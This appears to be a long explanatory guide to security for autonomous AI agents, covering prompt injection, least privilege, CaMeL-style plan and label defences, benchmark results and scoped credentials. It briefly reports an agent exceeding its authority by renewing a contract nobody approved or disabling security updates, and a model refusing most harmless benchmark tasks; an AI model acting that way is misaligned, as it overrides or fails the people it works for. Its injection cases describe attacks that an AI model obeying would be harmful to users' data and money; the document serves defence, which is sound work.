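# Security practice for autonomous AI agents: application controls and operational controls

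## What AI agents do and where protection can be placed

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Organisations use agents to fix software, answer customers, file expenses and pay bills. This work requires access to mailboxes, code repositories and payment systems. Agent security is the practice of preventing an agent from causing harm with that access, whether because an attacker has manipulated it or because it has misjudged its task. Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed comments sent to the US government on agent security and found wide agreement that existing security principles still apply but need adapting.

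An agent differs from a chatbot or an ordinary program in that the model picks the next step. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Suppose an agent is filing receipts from a business trip and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent might notice that it doesn't know the cap and ask whether to look up the company's policy before it tries again, though no developer scripted those steps.

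The goals can also be loose. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example "Minimise downtime for this server". An agent with that goal might switch off security updates because they cause reboots.

### One tool call, from model to affected system

A language model produces text. Everything else an agent does depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and working environment. When the agent needs another program or service, it makes a tool call, a request to use that program. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the exchange between model and harness, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for heads of corporate security, covers the credentials and the system at the far end. OpenAI's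 guide also has a convenient example, an agent that processes invoices and may pay the approved ones. One payment would run roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the invoice, and a description of each available tool with the inputs that tool accepts.
2. The model returns a structured request: the name of the payment tool, with the vendor and the amount filled in. No money has moved.
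3. The harness reads the request and runs the code behind the tool. The model never receives that code, only the description and, later, the result.
4. The code presents a credential to the payment system. OpenAI recommends a task-scoped credential, a short-lived access token valid only for one task and one resource, and advises keeping credentials out of the text the model reads.
5. The payment system checks the credential, applies its own rules, and pays or refuses.
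6. The harness passes the result back to the model, which asks for another tool or ends the task.

So the model only proposes actions, and other software carries them out. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways attackers can reach agents, therefore recommends treating the model as an untrusted source of code and checking its output before anything runs. Each handover in the list is a place to make that check.

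Some of these steps offer a better chance of protection than others. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the customer's software usually learns of these calls after they have finished. The harness does not isolate the agent from the machine it runs on unless someone has set up that isolation separately. The credential in step 4 shows that the caller may use the payment system, but not whether this particular payment was part of the job.

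### Prompt injection, least privilege and blast radius

The best-known way to make an agent act against its user's wishes is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it.

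David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks security professionals underrate the problem because it resembles one they have already solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database can never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C expects that attacks on language models can only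 be made rarer and less damaging.

Filtering out suspicious text offers only limited protection. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks now resemble the confidence tricks people play on office workers. In testing, one attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user made a particular request. OpenAI bases its defense on a comparison with a customer service worker who can grant refunds. The worker will sometimes meet a convincing liar, so the employer's software caps the refunds.

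An agent can also do harm without an attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included this risk in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which sought the comments that Riggs and colleagues later reviewed. Besides attacks and planted backdoors, the request lists models that nobody has compromised but that pursue the wrong objective. In such a case, there is no malicious text for a filter to detect.

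Both dangers make the agent's access matter more. Least privilege is the old rule that an actor should have only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent that breaks this rule. To save trouble, an organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits everything the agent can do. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent. Narrower permissions would have helped, as would checking them at each request, because a permission granted at start-up can be badly out of date by the time it is used.

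Blast radius is the harm an agent could still cause with all its controls working. OpenAI distinguishes it from the agent's reach, which is all the data, systems and destinations the agent can access. OpenAI also asks what the worst effect is that the agent can complete before someone or something else has to decide. For example, an agent might summarise customer cases and draft replies that a person must approve. The agent can't send a bad reply alone, but it has already read the sensitive records, and approving replies doesn't stop it from leaking them by another permitted route.

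### How conventional security divides the work

In most organisations, two groups protect software. CISA's *Work Role Categories*, a catalogue of security jobs from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has one role for analysing the security of applications and another for planning and running system tests. Other roles analyse the data that defensive tools collect, and investigate and respond to incidents. CISA files software security assessment under "Design and Development" and defensive cybersecurity under "Protection and Defense". The two groups overlap a little, since assessors examine existing applications as well as new ones, but most application security work happens before release. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft framework of security practices for teams to build into their development process, falls under application security.

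Security operations is the work of monitoring systems that are already running. It is usually done by a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. In *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David S explains that a SOC is often separate from the staff who run the service, so that nobody is the only check on their own work. A SOC's main tool collects telemetry, the records a running system produces about what it does, compares them against rules, and raises alerts for analysts to sort. If an alert is real, the next step is containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading by halting work, revoking access or cutting connections.

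David S also argues that a well-designed service may not need a full SOC. If each component has a single purpose, few kinds of attack remain possible, and the team that runs the service can identify them and write an alert for each. This is sensible advice for the cloud services David S had in mind. It also shows that the division of labour between testers and analysts depends on developers having defined the program's paths. Testers can exercise those paths before release, and analysts can recognise trouble afterwards because they know what the paths look like in the logs.

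Agents make both risk assessment before deployment and monitoring harder. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may act differently on identical prompts and may chain tools in unanticipated sequences, which makes it hard to assess the risks fully before deployment. Monitoring tools may miss an agent that does the wrong thing with valid credentials, because it may break none of the rules they check. Wallsten's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

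The difference between agents and ordinary programs is partly one of degree. Ordinary programs also stray from their developers' intentions, as in SQL injection. But when a developer fixes such a flaw, the program returns to its defined path, while an agent is useful because it doesn't have one.

### When a control acts and where it sits

Most protections fall into three categories. An application control is a protection that developers design into the agent's software and test before release. An external limit is a restriction that a system outside the agent enforces and that the model cannot change by reasoning or persuasion. An operational control is a protection that people and tools maintain while the agent runs, such as monitoring, access review and incident response.

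Controls differ in when they act and where they sit, and the two vary independently. The phrase "application versus operational" causes a good deal of confusion because it merges them. A test before release can examine the model's resistance to injected instructions or a spending cap inside the payment system. A confirmation prompt sits in the harness, which is part of the application, but it acts while the agent runs.

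A policy engine is hard to classify as solely an application control or an operational control. It is a program that checks each action an agent proposes against written rules, then allows, blocks or escalates it. Developers write those rules much as they write other code, and OpenAI advises testing the engine's decisions against the expected outcomes. But the engine runs outside the agent and decides on each action when the agent proposes it. The rules may go untested if the application team considers the engine an operations matter, and the SOC may never review blocked actions if it considers the engine just more code.

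Published lists of controls sort them by different criteria, so they don't settle the matter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort controls by stage, from design through development and deployment to operation. NIST sorts them by place, in the model or in the surrounding system, and adds a category for human oversight. Continuous monitoring is grouped with prompt-writing, and network permissions with human approvals. OpenAI's guide lists five positions, four of which are places.

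### The invoice agent and the lapsing subscription

In OpenAI's invoice example, the agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing depends on the service, so the agent tries to renew it. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, but a renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody asked the agent to enter into one.

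OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would handle this renewal. The employee recognises a new commitment and takes it to someone with the authority to approve it. Conventional software stops because a renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing supports its task and attempt the payment. The comparison idealises the employee, since people also sign things they shouldn't, which is one reason companies restrict who may sign. In the agent's case, there is no attacker or stolen credential, and every component permits the payment, even though the organisation never authorised the commitment.

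OpenAI's five positions for controls, applied to the renewal, come out like this:

| Position | Work before release | What it could do about the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Model and orchestration | Train and instruct the model to ask before any new commitment | The agent asks a person, if its judgement holds |
| Agent and tool boundary | Write down the task's scope and test the check | A policy engine finds that a renewal is not an approved invoice, and blocks or escalates it |
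| Resource and destination boundary | Set and test the payment system's own rules | The system refuses any payment without a matching approved invoice; a bare spending cap would let this one through |
| Runtime and network boundary | Restrict which destinations the agent can reach | The network blocks the vendor's renewal page, but the payment system has to stay reachable |
| Detection and response | Choose what raises an alert and rehearse the response | Staff notice the attempt, stop the agent and revoke its access, perhaps after the contract has taken effect |

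Security teams' existing controls do rather badly here, because the renewal would pass a spending cap, a list of approved vendors and a credential check. Comparing the renewal with the task catches it, but someone must first have stated the task precisely enough for a program to make the comparison. A rule that forbids subscription renewals works only if its author thought of renewals. Allowing only approved invoices avoids that problem, but it will also hold up unusual legitimate payments. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push people towards less governed tools.

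Instructions to the model, by contrast, can cover commitments that no rule-writer foresaw, because the model can recognise an unfamiliar contract, but they fail whenever the model misjudges. OpenAI wants them backed by enforced controls and holds that no single layer can determine that an action is safe. An organisation with limited staff and money still has to decide which layer to rely on most, and there are four main positions on that.

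- **Protection in the application:** developers should build safe behaviour into the agent and its harness, and test it before release, because a flaw they remove there never reaches a live system.
- **Limits outside the agent:** since no one can guarantee what a model will do, systems it cannot influence should decide which of its proposed actions take effect.
- **Monitoring and response:** no test or rule will anticipate everything an agent does, so safety depends on people and tools that watch it run and can step in quickly.
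- **Controls matched to autonomy:** the right mix depends on the agent's agency, meaning the range of actions it is permitted to take, and on its autonomy, meaning how far it decides and acts without human approval.

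## The case for building protection into the application

Advocates of protection in the application start from the practical point that nobody has to notice a flaw later if the design rules it out. If the invoice agent has a tool that can enter into contracts, somebody has to catch every misuse among thousands of routine payments for as long as the agent runs, and leaving the tool out avoids that work.

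The standard defence against SQL injection is a good precedent for building protection into the application, because it works whether or not anyone is monitoring the system. SQL injection exploits a confusion between code and data. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI search company Perplexity's response to NIST's request for comments, calls agents perhaps the most severe case of this confusion so far. Since the model can't separate code from data, developers have to do it in the software around the model.

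Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, argues against relying on a filter that recognises malicious text, the obvious alternative to building protection into the application. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. An attacker who sends 500 different emails can expect about five to get past such a filter.

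Developers also know what the agent is for. A payment to a software vendor looks ordinary to an analyst, but the developer knows that this agent should pay only against approved invoices and can make the payment tool require one. The tool is ordinary code, so developers can repeat a test on every release and rely on the result more than on a test of the model, which may act differently on identical prompts. The main techniques therefore move decisions from the model into code.

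### Narrow tools and filtered data

The easiest technique is to give the agent tools that can't do much. For example, it can have a tool that fetches one invoice by its number instead of one that runs any database query. The model then chooses only the number, and the tool's code can check the number's format before it touches the database. The payment tool can likewise reject any amount that differs from the approved one, regardless of the model's reasoning.

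*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme form of this approach, the "action-selector" pattern. The model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result, so no outsider's text can reach it through a tool. For example, the model can open a web page for the user but can't read it.

The "map-reduce" pattern lets the agent read untrusted content but restricts the answers it can return. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and send them to the accounts department. A separate model call reads each file and may return only yes or no. Hidden instructions in a file can change only the answer for that file, but someone in accounts may still receive and open a malicious file.

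It is hard to say how narrow is narrow enough. For a coding agent that needs outside documentation, the same paper suggests showing it only a formal list of functions whose names are limited to, say, 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title, wondered whether a creative attacker could still do damage in 30 characters. With only this list, the agent would also lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

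Filtering data by the user's own permissions addresses a different danger, that an agent will show people data they have no right to see. Developers sometimes handle this with an instruction in the prompt, such as "only show users their own department's records", but users can get a model to ignore its instructions. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, advise against relying on such instructions and want the check to happen when the agent retrieves the data. The retrieval tool passes the employee's identity to the company's existing access system, and the database returns only records that the employee could normally open. Only those records reach the model, so it can't reveal, for example, a salary that the employee isn't allowed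 to see.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of excessive access, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

The filter has two gaps. First, the user's permissions may be very broad. AWS, in its guidance on secure development for agents, warns that they may cover mass export or deletion, and suggests an extra authentication step or a chain of approvals for such operations. Second, the filter doesn't control what the agent does with data the user is allowed to read. A finance manager may be entitled to read the whole ledger, so the filter will pass it to the manager's agent. If an attacker's email then causes the agent to send the ledger elsewhere, the data leaks even though the permissions were correct.

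### Separating the reading of text from the choice of actions

Closing that second gap means keeping the attacker's text away from whatever chooses the agent's actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed doing this with two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answers are stored in named containers. The privileged model can then issue a command such as "display summary 1 to the user" without receiving the contents of summary 1.

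This stops an email from adding an action, but an email can still corrupt the values that a legitimate action uses. For example, if the user asks the agent to send a document to Bob, the quarantined model has to find his address in the meeting notes, where hidden text can make it return the attacker's address instead. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes this flaw and presents a system called CaMeL to fix it.

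CaMeL adds labels that record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a study led from Microsoft, set out how such labels combine. Data derived from a trusted and an untrusted source counts as untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, software compares the labels with a rule for that tool. Two rules cover most cases:

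- A consequential action may go ahead only if trusted data led to the decision, and only if the arguments that matter are trusted too.
- Data may leave only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

*SPA* (August 2026) describes a design along these lines that blocks a call if even one argument is not trusted enough. The quarantined model's output keeps the labels of its input, so having the model copy out a suspicious bank account number does not make it trusted.

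### CaMeL on the invoice agent

Suppose a clerk tells the invoice agent to pay the next invoice in the queue. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns that request into a short program, written in a cut-down version of Python, before anyone opens the invoice. For this request, the program might be:

```
invoice = next_invoice()
bill = ask_reader("Find the vendor, amount and bank account", invoice)
pay(vendor=bill.vendor, amount=bill.amount, account=bill.account)
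```

CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, then fetches the invoice. It stores the text where the privileged model can't access it and labels it as coming from outside.

On the second line, the quarantined model reads the text and has to return a vendor, an amount and an account. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the company's bank statements to a stranger, no email is sent, because the quarantined model has no email tool and the program has no line that sends email. The instruction can at most make the three returned values wrong.

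It may well do so, for example by replacing the vendor's bank account with the attacker's. So on the third line, the interpreter checks the labels before it calls the payment tool. The account number came from an outsider's document, so a strict rule would refuse the payment, but it would also refuse every other invoice. The organisation needs a more useful rule that allows payment if the account matches the vendor register and the amount matches an approved order, and otherwise requires a person's approval. Willison describes the same arrangement for email, where messages to known addresses go straight out and others wait for approval.

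The interpreter is part of the agent's own software, which makes CaMeL an application control, but the model cannot override it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, confirms that under a fixed plan an injection cannot add calls and can only make an answer wrong. It also shows that labels must follow decisions as well as data, because if what a program does depends on the value of a private record, anyone who sees what it does learns something about the record.

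CaMeL would also have stopped the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example, which involved no attacker, because the agent learns that the subscription is lapsing only once the program is running, when it can no longer add a step. But the protection depends on how the clerk words the request. If the clerk asks it to "keep our vendor accounts in good order", the privileged model might write a renewal into the program, and the label check might pass it because a plan made from the user's request counts as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues state explicitly that these designs address attacks but not the model's own misreadings.

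Labels need upkeep, too, because every tool needs a rule and someone to maintain it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect a firm with hundreds of internal services to end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules that nobody audits centrally. Labels also tend to spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up carrying every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. To ease adoption, *APPA* (2026) lets an organisation start with some tools unlabelled and add labels gradually.

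### The AgentDojo results and the 2026 successors

Researchers usually compare these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, chat service and travel agency. It also has 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve by planting text in what the agent reads. Researchers report the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes.

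CaMeL's developers wrote in 2025 that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo in terms of security, but this protection reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% from the first version of the CaMeL paper, and Kolluri and colleagues report that agents with designs of this kind complete up to 30% fewer tasks than agents without such protection.

Later tests of CaMeL have produced consistent results for security but widely different task completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reran CaMeL on 629 attacks and none succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against SecureClaw's 59. This may understate CaMeL's performance, because a competitor ran the test and did so through an adapter. CaMeL is sensitive to set-up because its privileged model has to write code for handling tool results it will never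 see, so it needs an exact description of their format in advance.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, supplied those descriptions and tested newer models. Their October study rebuilt AgentDojo for teams of agents, in which a coordinating agent hands subtasks to specialists. It compared unprotected teams, teams in which each agent ran CaMeL by itself, and teams using an extension called multi-CaMeL. The researchers made 949 attacks on each combination of model and design, and these are the shares that succeeded:

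| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom rows somewhat weaken the case for CaMeL. Strong models resist these particular attacks almost completely without it, so the benchmark can no longer show much benefit for them. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that such models are safe, since attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model tested on a large scale. The study used no label rules, so the figures measure the fixed plan alone.

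The cost in completed work has fallen as models have improved. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL took off less than one further point for those two. (On the rebuilt AgentDojo, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the setting looked to it like a prompt injection test, so its completion figures there are hard to interpret.)

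Kolluri and colleagues think agents should be judged by how many tasks they finish without human approval, rather than by how many they finish overall. An ordinary agent completes more tasks partly because a person approves its risky actions. If the labels show that an action is safe, nobody needs to approve it. On the AgentDojo tasks, using OpenAI's o3-mini model, an unprotected agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% without any approval. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES, an earlier Microsoft design that also hides untrusted text from the planning model, reached 50.1%. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, which is given the rules in advance and plans around them, finished 59.1%.

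This is a good argument for any organisation whose staff spend the day approving agents' actions. It depends on the labels and rules being right, and the study didn't measure attacks in AgentDojo, because the design is meant to exclude them. It did measure them in WASP, a test with simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, where between 15% and 61% of attacks diverted the unprotected agent, depending on the model and site, and none diverted PRUDENTIA. But the user's tasks in WASP were only to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which requires the agent to read anything untrusted.

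CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only filter or reword text, because CaMeL writes a whole program where an ordinary agent picks one tool. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) says the overhead of data tracking limits its use where quick responses matter. The delay is probably tolerable for processing invoices, but less so when a customer is waiting in a chat window.

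### Sensitive data, untrusted content and a way out

Most teams won't build a custom interpreter, but they can follow a simpler design rule. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs data worth stealing, a way to give the agent instructions and a way to get the data out, so removing any one of these prevents the theft.

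Many useful agents don't need to combine private data, content from outsiders and a way to send information out. A research agent can browse the web if it holds no private data. An agent that answers employees' questions from internal policies can hold confidential material if outsiders can't write to its sources. An agent can sort incoming complaints with access to the full customer file if all it can do is put them in an internal queue.

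The rule excludes much of what people want from an agent, though. An email assistant that answers messages has access to a private mailbox, reads strangers' text and writes to the outside world. A support agent that looks up a customer's account and replies also does all three. So does the invoice agent, which reads vendors' documents, sees the company's finances and sends money out. CaMeL is partly an attempt to make such agents possible by letting a system have all three capabilities while preventing the untrusted text from directing their use.

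Dividing the capabilities among several agents can leave the system vulnerable even if each agent obeys the rule, as Peters-Gill and colleagues show. In their demonstration, one agent could query a database of job applicants, another could send messages, and a coordinator passed work between them. Each ran CaMeL separately. Text planted in the database still caused the applicants' details to be sent to an outside address. The coordinator had included the result of the database query in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. Developers whose agents lack this separation should apply the rule to the group of agents as a whole.

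The rule also addresses only theft, but injected text can do other damage. An agent with no outside connection can still delete a folder because a document it read contained an instruction to do so.

### From threat model to retest

These techniques protect an agent only if developers apply them to the right dangers and keep them working as the agent changes. Doing this requires ordinary secure development practices with a few additions.

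Building protection into the application begins with a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, by what route, and what they could gain. AWS places this in the design stage, when changes are still easy to make. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting from current catalogues of attacks on AI, such as those from the security non-profits OWASP and MITRE. For the invoice agent, developers would list every source of text that an outsider can write to (invoices, vendor emails, perhaps the notes field in the vendor register) and trace each one to the tools it could influence. The threat model should also include failures that involve no attacker, such as the renewal.

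In *The Agentic SDLC*, written for the American insurer GEICO, Anderson (2026) argues that threat modelling matters more when AI agents write code than it did when people wrote it. An agent has only what someone has written down, so it lacks a human engineer's unwritten knowledge of which parts of a system may trust each other. An agent that pays bills has much the same limitation.

The next job is reviewing dependencies, the outside components the agent relies on. AWS and the Australian agency both recommend keeping a software bill of materials, an inventory of every component, so that a team can quickly tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects its software. An agent's tools belong in the inventory, and the Australian agency also wants an approved list of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies. Agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so the guidance asks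 for descriptions in a standard format without promotional language. Anderson would also review the files that configure an agent's behaviour and protect them as carefully as live passwords, because anyone who can edit them can change everything the agent produces.

Testing tools one at a time isn't enough, because harm often comes from using them in sequence. A tool that reads vendor emails and a tool that updates the vendor register may each be harmless alone, but together they let an email change where the company sends its money. Ten tools make 90 ordered pairs, which a team can check by hand if it first marks which tools read outside text and which have consequences. Longer chains need automated tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm. The Australian guidance also calls for tests at different levels of autonomy and with different tools and resources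 available.

All this has to happen again when something changes. Unlike a change to help text in ordinary software, a reworded prompt can change what an agent does. AWS therefore advises treating prompts as code, which means that developers store them under version control and a colleague reviews each change before automated tests run. During early experiments, AWS recommends recording each version of a prompt with the exact model, its settings and its test results, so that a team that sees new behaviour can find out what changed. The Australian agency also recommends being able to go back to the last version known to behave well. If an agent depends on a supplier's model, this works only while the supplier keeps the old model available.

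### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Critics object that a fixed plan suits open-ended work badly, and the evidence largely supports them. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the agent committed to its plan before seeing any data, and the data then required an extra step that the plan didn't include. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most could not support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads along the way.

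The drawbacks of this can be large for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planning model wrote out every contingency before it saw the screen, including what to do if a cookie notice appeared. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four in plans for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unrestricted ones, and a misleading screen could still steer them down the wrong branch of a plan. Label rules do little to prevent this because "click at this point" has no fixed meaning that a rule could allow or forbid, whereas "send this email to this person" does. This is another reason to prefer narrow tools to a mouse and a screen.

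Defenders can partly answer this objection because a plan needn't be completely fixed. FIDES lets the planning model read untrusted text when it must, then treats the model's subsequent decisions as untrusted. PRUDENTIA can instead ask the user to vouch for the text. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the agent can do them all after the user approves the email once, instead of asking for approval ten times. This relies on human judgement again, and a tired user might vouch for the wrong email.

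Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they deliberately designed their patterns to stop agents from doing arbitrary tasks. That restriction seems reasonable for paying invoices or checking expenses, where the steps are much the same every time. It doesn't suit an agent investigating why a server crashed, since each finding determines the next step. An organisation that wants such an agent will have to get most of its protection elsewhere.

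### Agents bought from a supplier

The other objection is that many organisations buy their agents, so only the supplier can build protection into them. The buyers can't rewrite the supplier's harness or add an interpreter to it, and often can't see whether it has one.

Part of the case still applies to purchased agents, because the buyer can implement some application controls itself. Filtering by user permissions happens in the buyer's own access system, so it works as long as the agent passes on the user's identity. The buyer usually decides which mailboxes and databases to connect, so it can apply the three-capabilities rule by leaving out a connection that would give the agent all three. It can also write narrow tools for the agent to use when reaching internal systems. If none of this is possible, the buyer can impose an external limit by putting a policy engine between the agent and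 its tools.

The buyer can also choose a better product. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that organisations use the design section of their guidance when selecting agents, and consult the American guidance on software bills of materials when buying. Buyers can check for the techniques described here by asking suppliers whether outside text ever reaches the model that chooses the actions, and whether the agent acts with the user's permissions or with a powerful account of its own. A supplier that can't answer probably hasn't designed the product with these risks in mind.

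However, answers given at purchase go out of date. If the supplier replaces the model or rewords the agent's prompts, the buyer has a different agent under the same name. The buyer can rerun its own test tasks, provided it has someone responsible for doing so and the supplier announces the change.

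## The case for limits enforced outside the agent

Limits enforced outside an agent apply to the actions it requests, regardless of how it chose them. A spending cap in the buyer's own payment system therefore still works after a supplier replaces the agent's model, even though the replacement can invalidate every test the buyer has run. Such limits also suit open-ended work, because an organisation can decide which results are unacceptable without planning the agent's steps.

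AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of the company's response to NIST, argues that a model cannot reliably enforce a boundary on itself, because injected text can override its instructions. AWS therefore wants the deciding check to sit outside the agent, where persuading the model cannot change it, and to be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same request. AWS calls this arrangement the "security box". Everything that passes between the agent and the outside world goes through the box, which determines the tools the agent can use, the operations it can perform and the data it can reach.

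The guide that the SANS Institute and AWS published in September 2026 also takes this position, stating that "the model is never the control," as Help Net Security reports. A check on each tool call still works after an attacker has misled the model. It also works on the agent's first day, before monitoring tools have learned how the agent normally behaves.

AWS sells such controls. Its AgentCore platform includes a policy engine, agent identities and isolated machines for running agents, and these match almost one for one the building blocks AWS recommended to NIST. Wallsten lists other commenters, including Perplexity and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike, who asked for at least one deterministic layer outside the model. The security companies also have products to sell, so this agreement is less independent than it looks. Wallsten warns that a published standard could favour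 firms whose designs already match it, though the market currently looks too fragmented for one firm to dictate the result. Stronger support for the technical argument comes from two policy institutes, which told NIST about adaptive attacks that got past defences against injection and similar manipulation more than 90% of the time.

The commenters disagree about how well existing security tools work for agents. AWS holds that traditional controls still fully apply. Li and colleagues, writing for Perplexity, consider many of them a poor match because they were designed for tightly scoped and mostly predictable software. Both can be right, since a spending cap limits an agent just as it limits a person, but an accountant's permissions may be far too broad for an agent that could use all of them within a minute.

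### From the clerk's sign-in to an expired credential

An outside check requires information about who is making a request and why, which a standing account for the agent doesn't provide. On AWS's platform, for example, the role that an agent runs under covers everything it does. According to AWS, the agent's software has to request temporary credentials with tighter limits to narrow the permissions for one operation.

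OpenAI's guide describes a way to give an agent authority one task at a time. For the invoice agent, it would run roughly like this:

1. **The user's identity.** A clerk signs in through the company's usual login and asks the agent to pay the day's approved invoices.
2. **The agent's identity.** The agent's software proves its own identity, separately from the clerk's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a registry, and want systems to refuse any agent or key the registry doesn't list.
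3. **The task token.** The company's identity service issues a token that names the clerk, the agent and the permitted purpose. The payment system doesn't accept this token.
4. **The exchange.** When the agent proposes a payment, the harness trades the task token for a task-scoped credential that works only for payments, only at the payment system, and perhaps for five minutes. The identity service can refuse at this point, before the agent gets anywhere near the money.
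5. **The check at the affected resource.** The payment system verifies the credential and decides whether this clerk, acting through this agent, may make this payment.
6. **Expiry.** The credential lapses after its five minutes and the task token lapses when the batch ends. The agent then has no right to pay anybody until someone gives it another task.

Anyone who steals a permanent key can use it until the company notices, but a stolen five-minute credential is of very little use. The records also improve. OpenAI wants them to connect the person, the agent, the task and the result, so an investigator can tell who authorized a payment.

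The fourth step already has a technical standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), which defines how software trades one token for another and allows both impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the new token makes the agent indistinguishable from the clerk, so nobody can tell from the payment log which of them made a payment. Under delegation, the token names both of them.

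Delegation is the better choice for agents, but the standards for it are unfinished. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to record who is acting for whom, although agents increasingly act for people across company boundaries. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a draft by engineers from AWS, OpenAI, the identity company Okta and others, would extend existing standards instead of inventing new ones. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, adopted the draft and had replaced it with a successor by September 2026.

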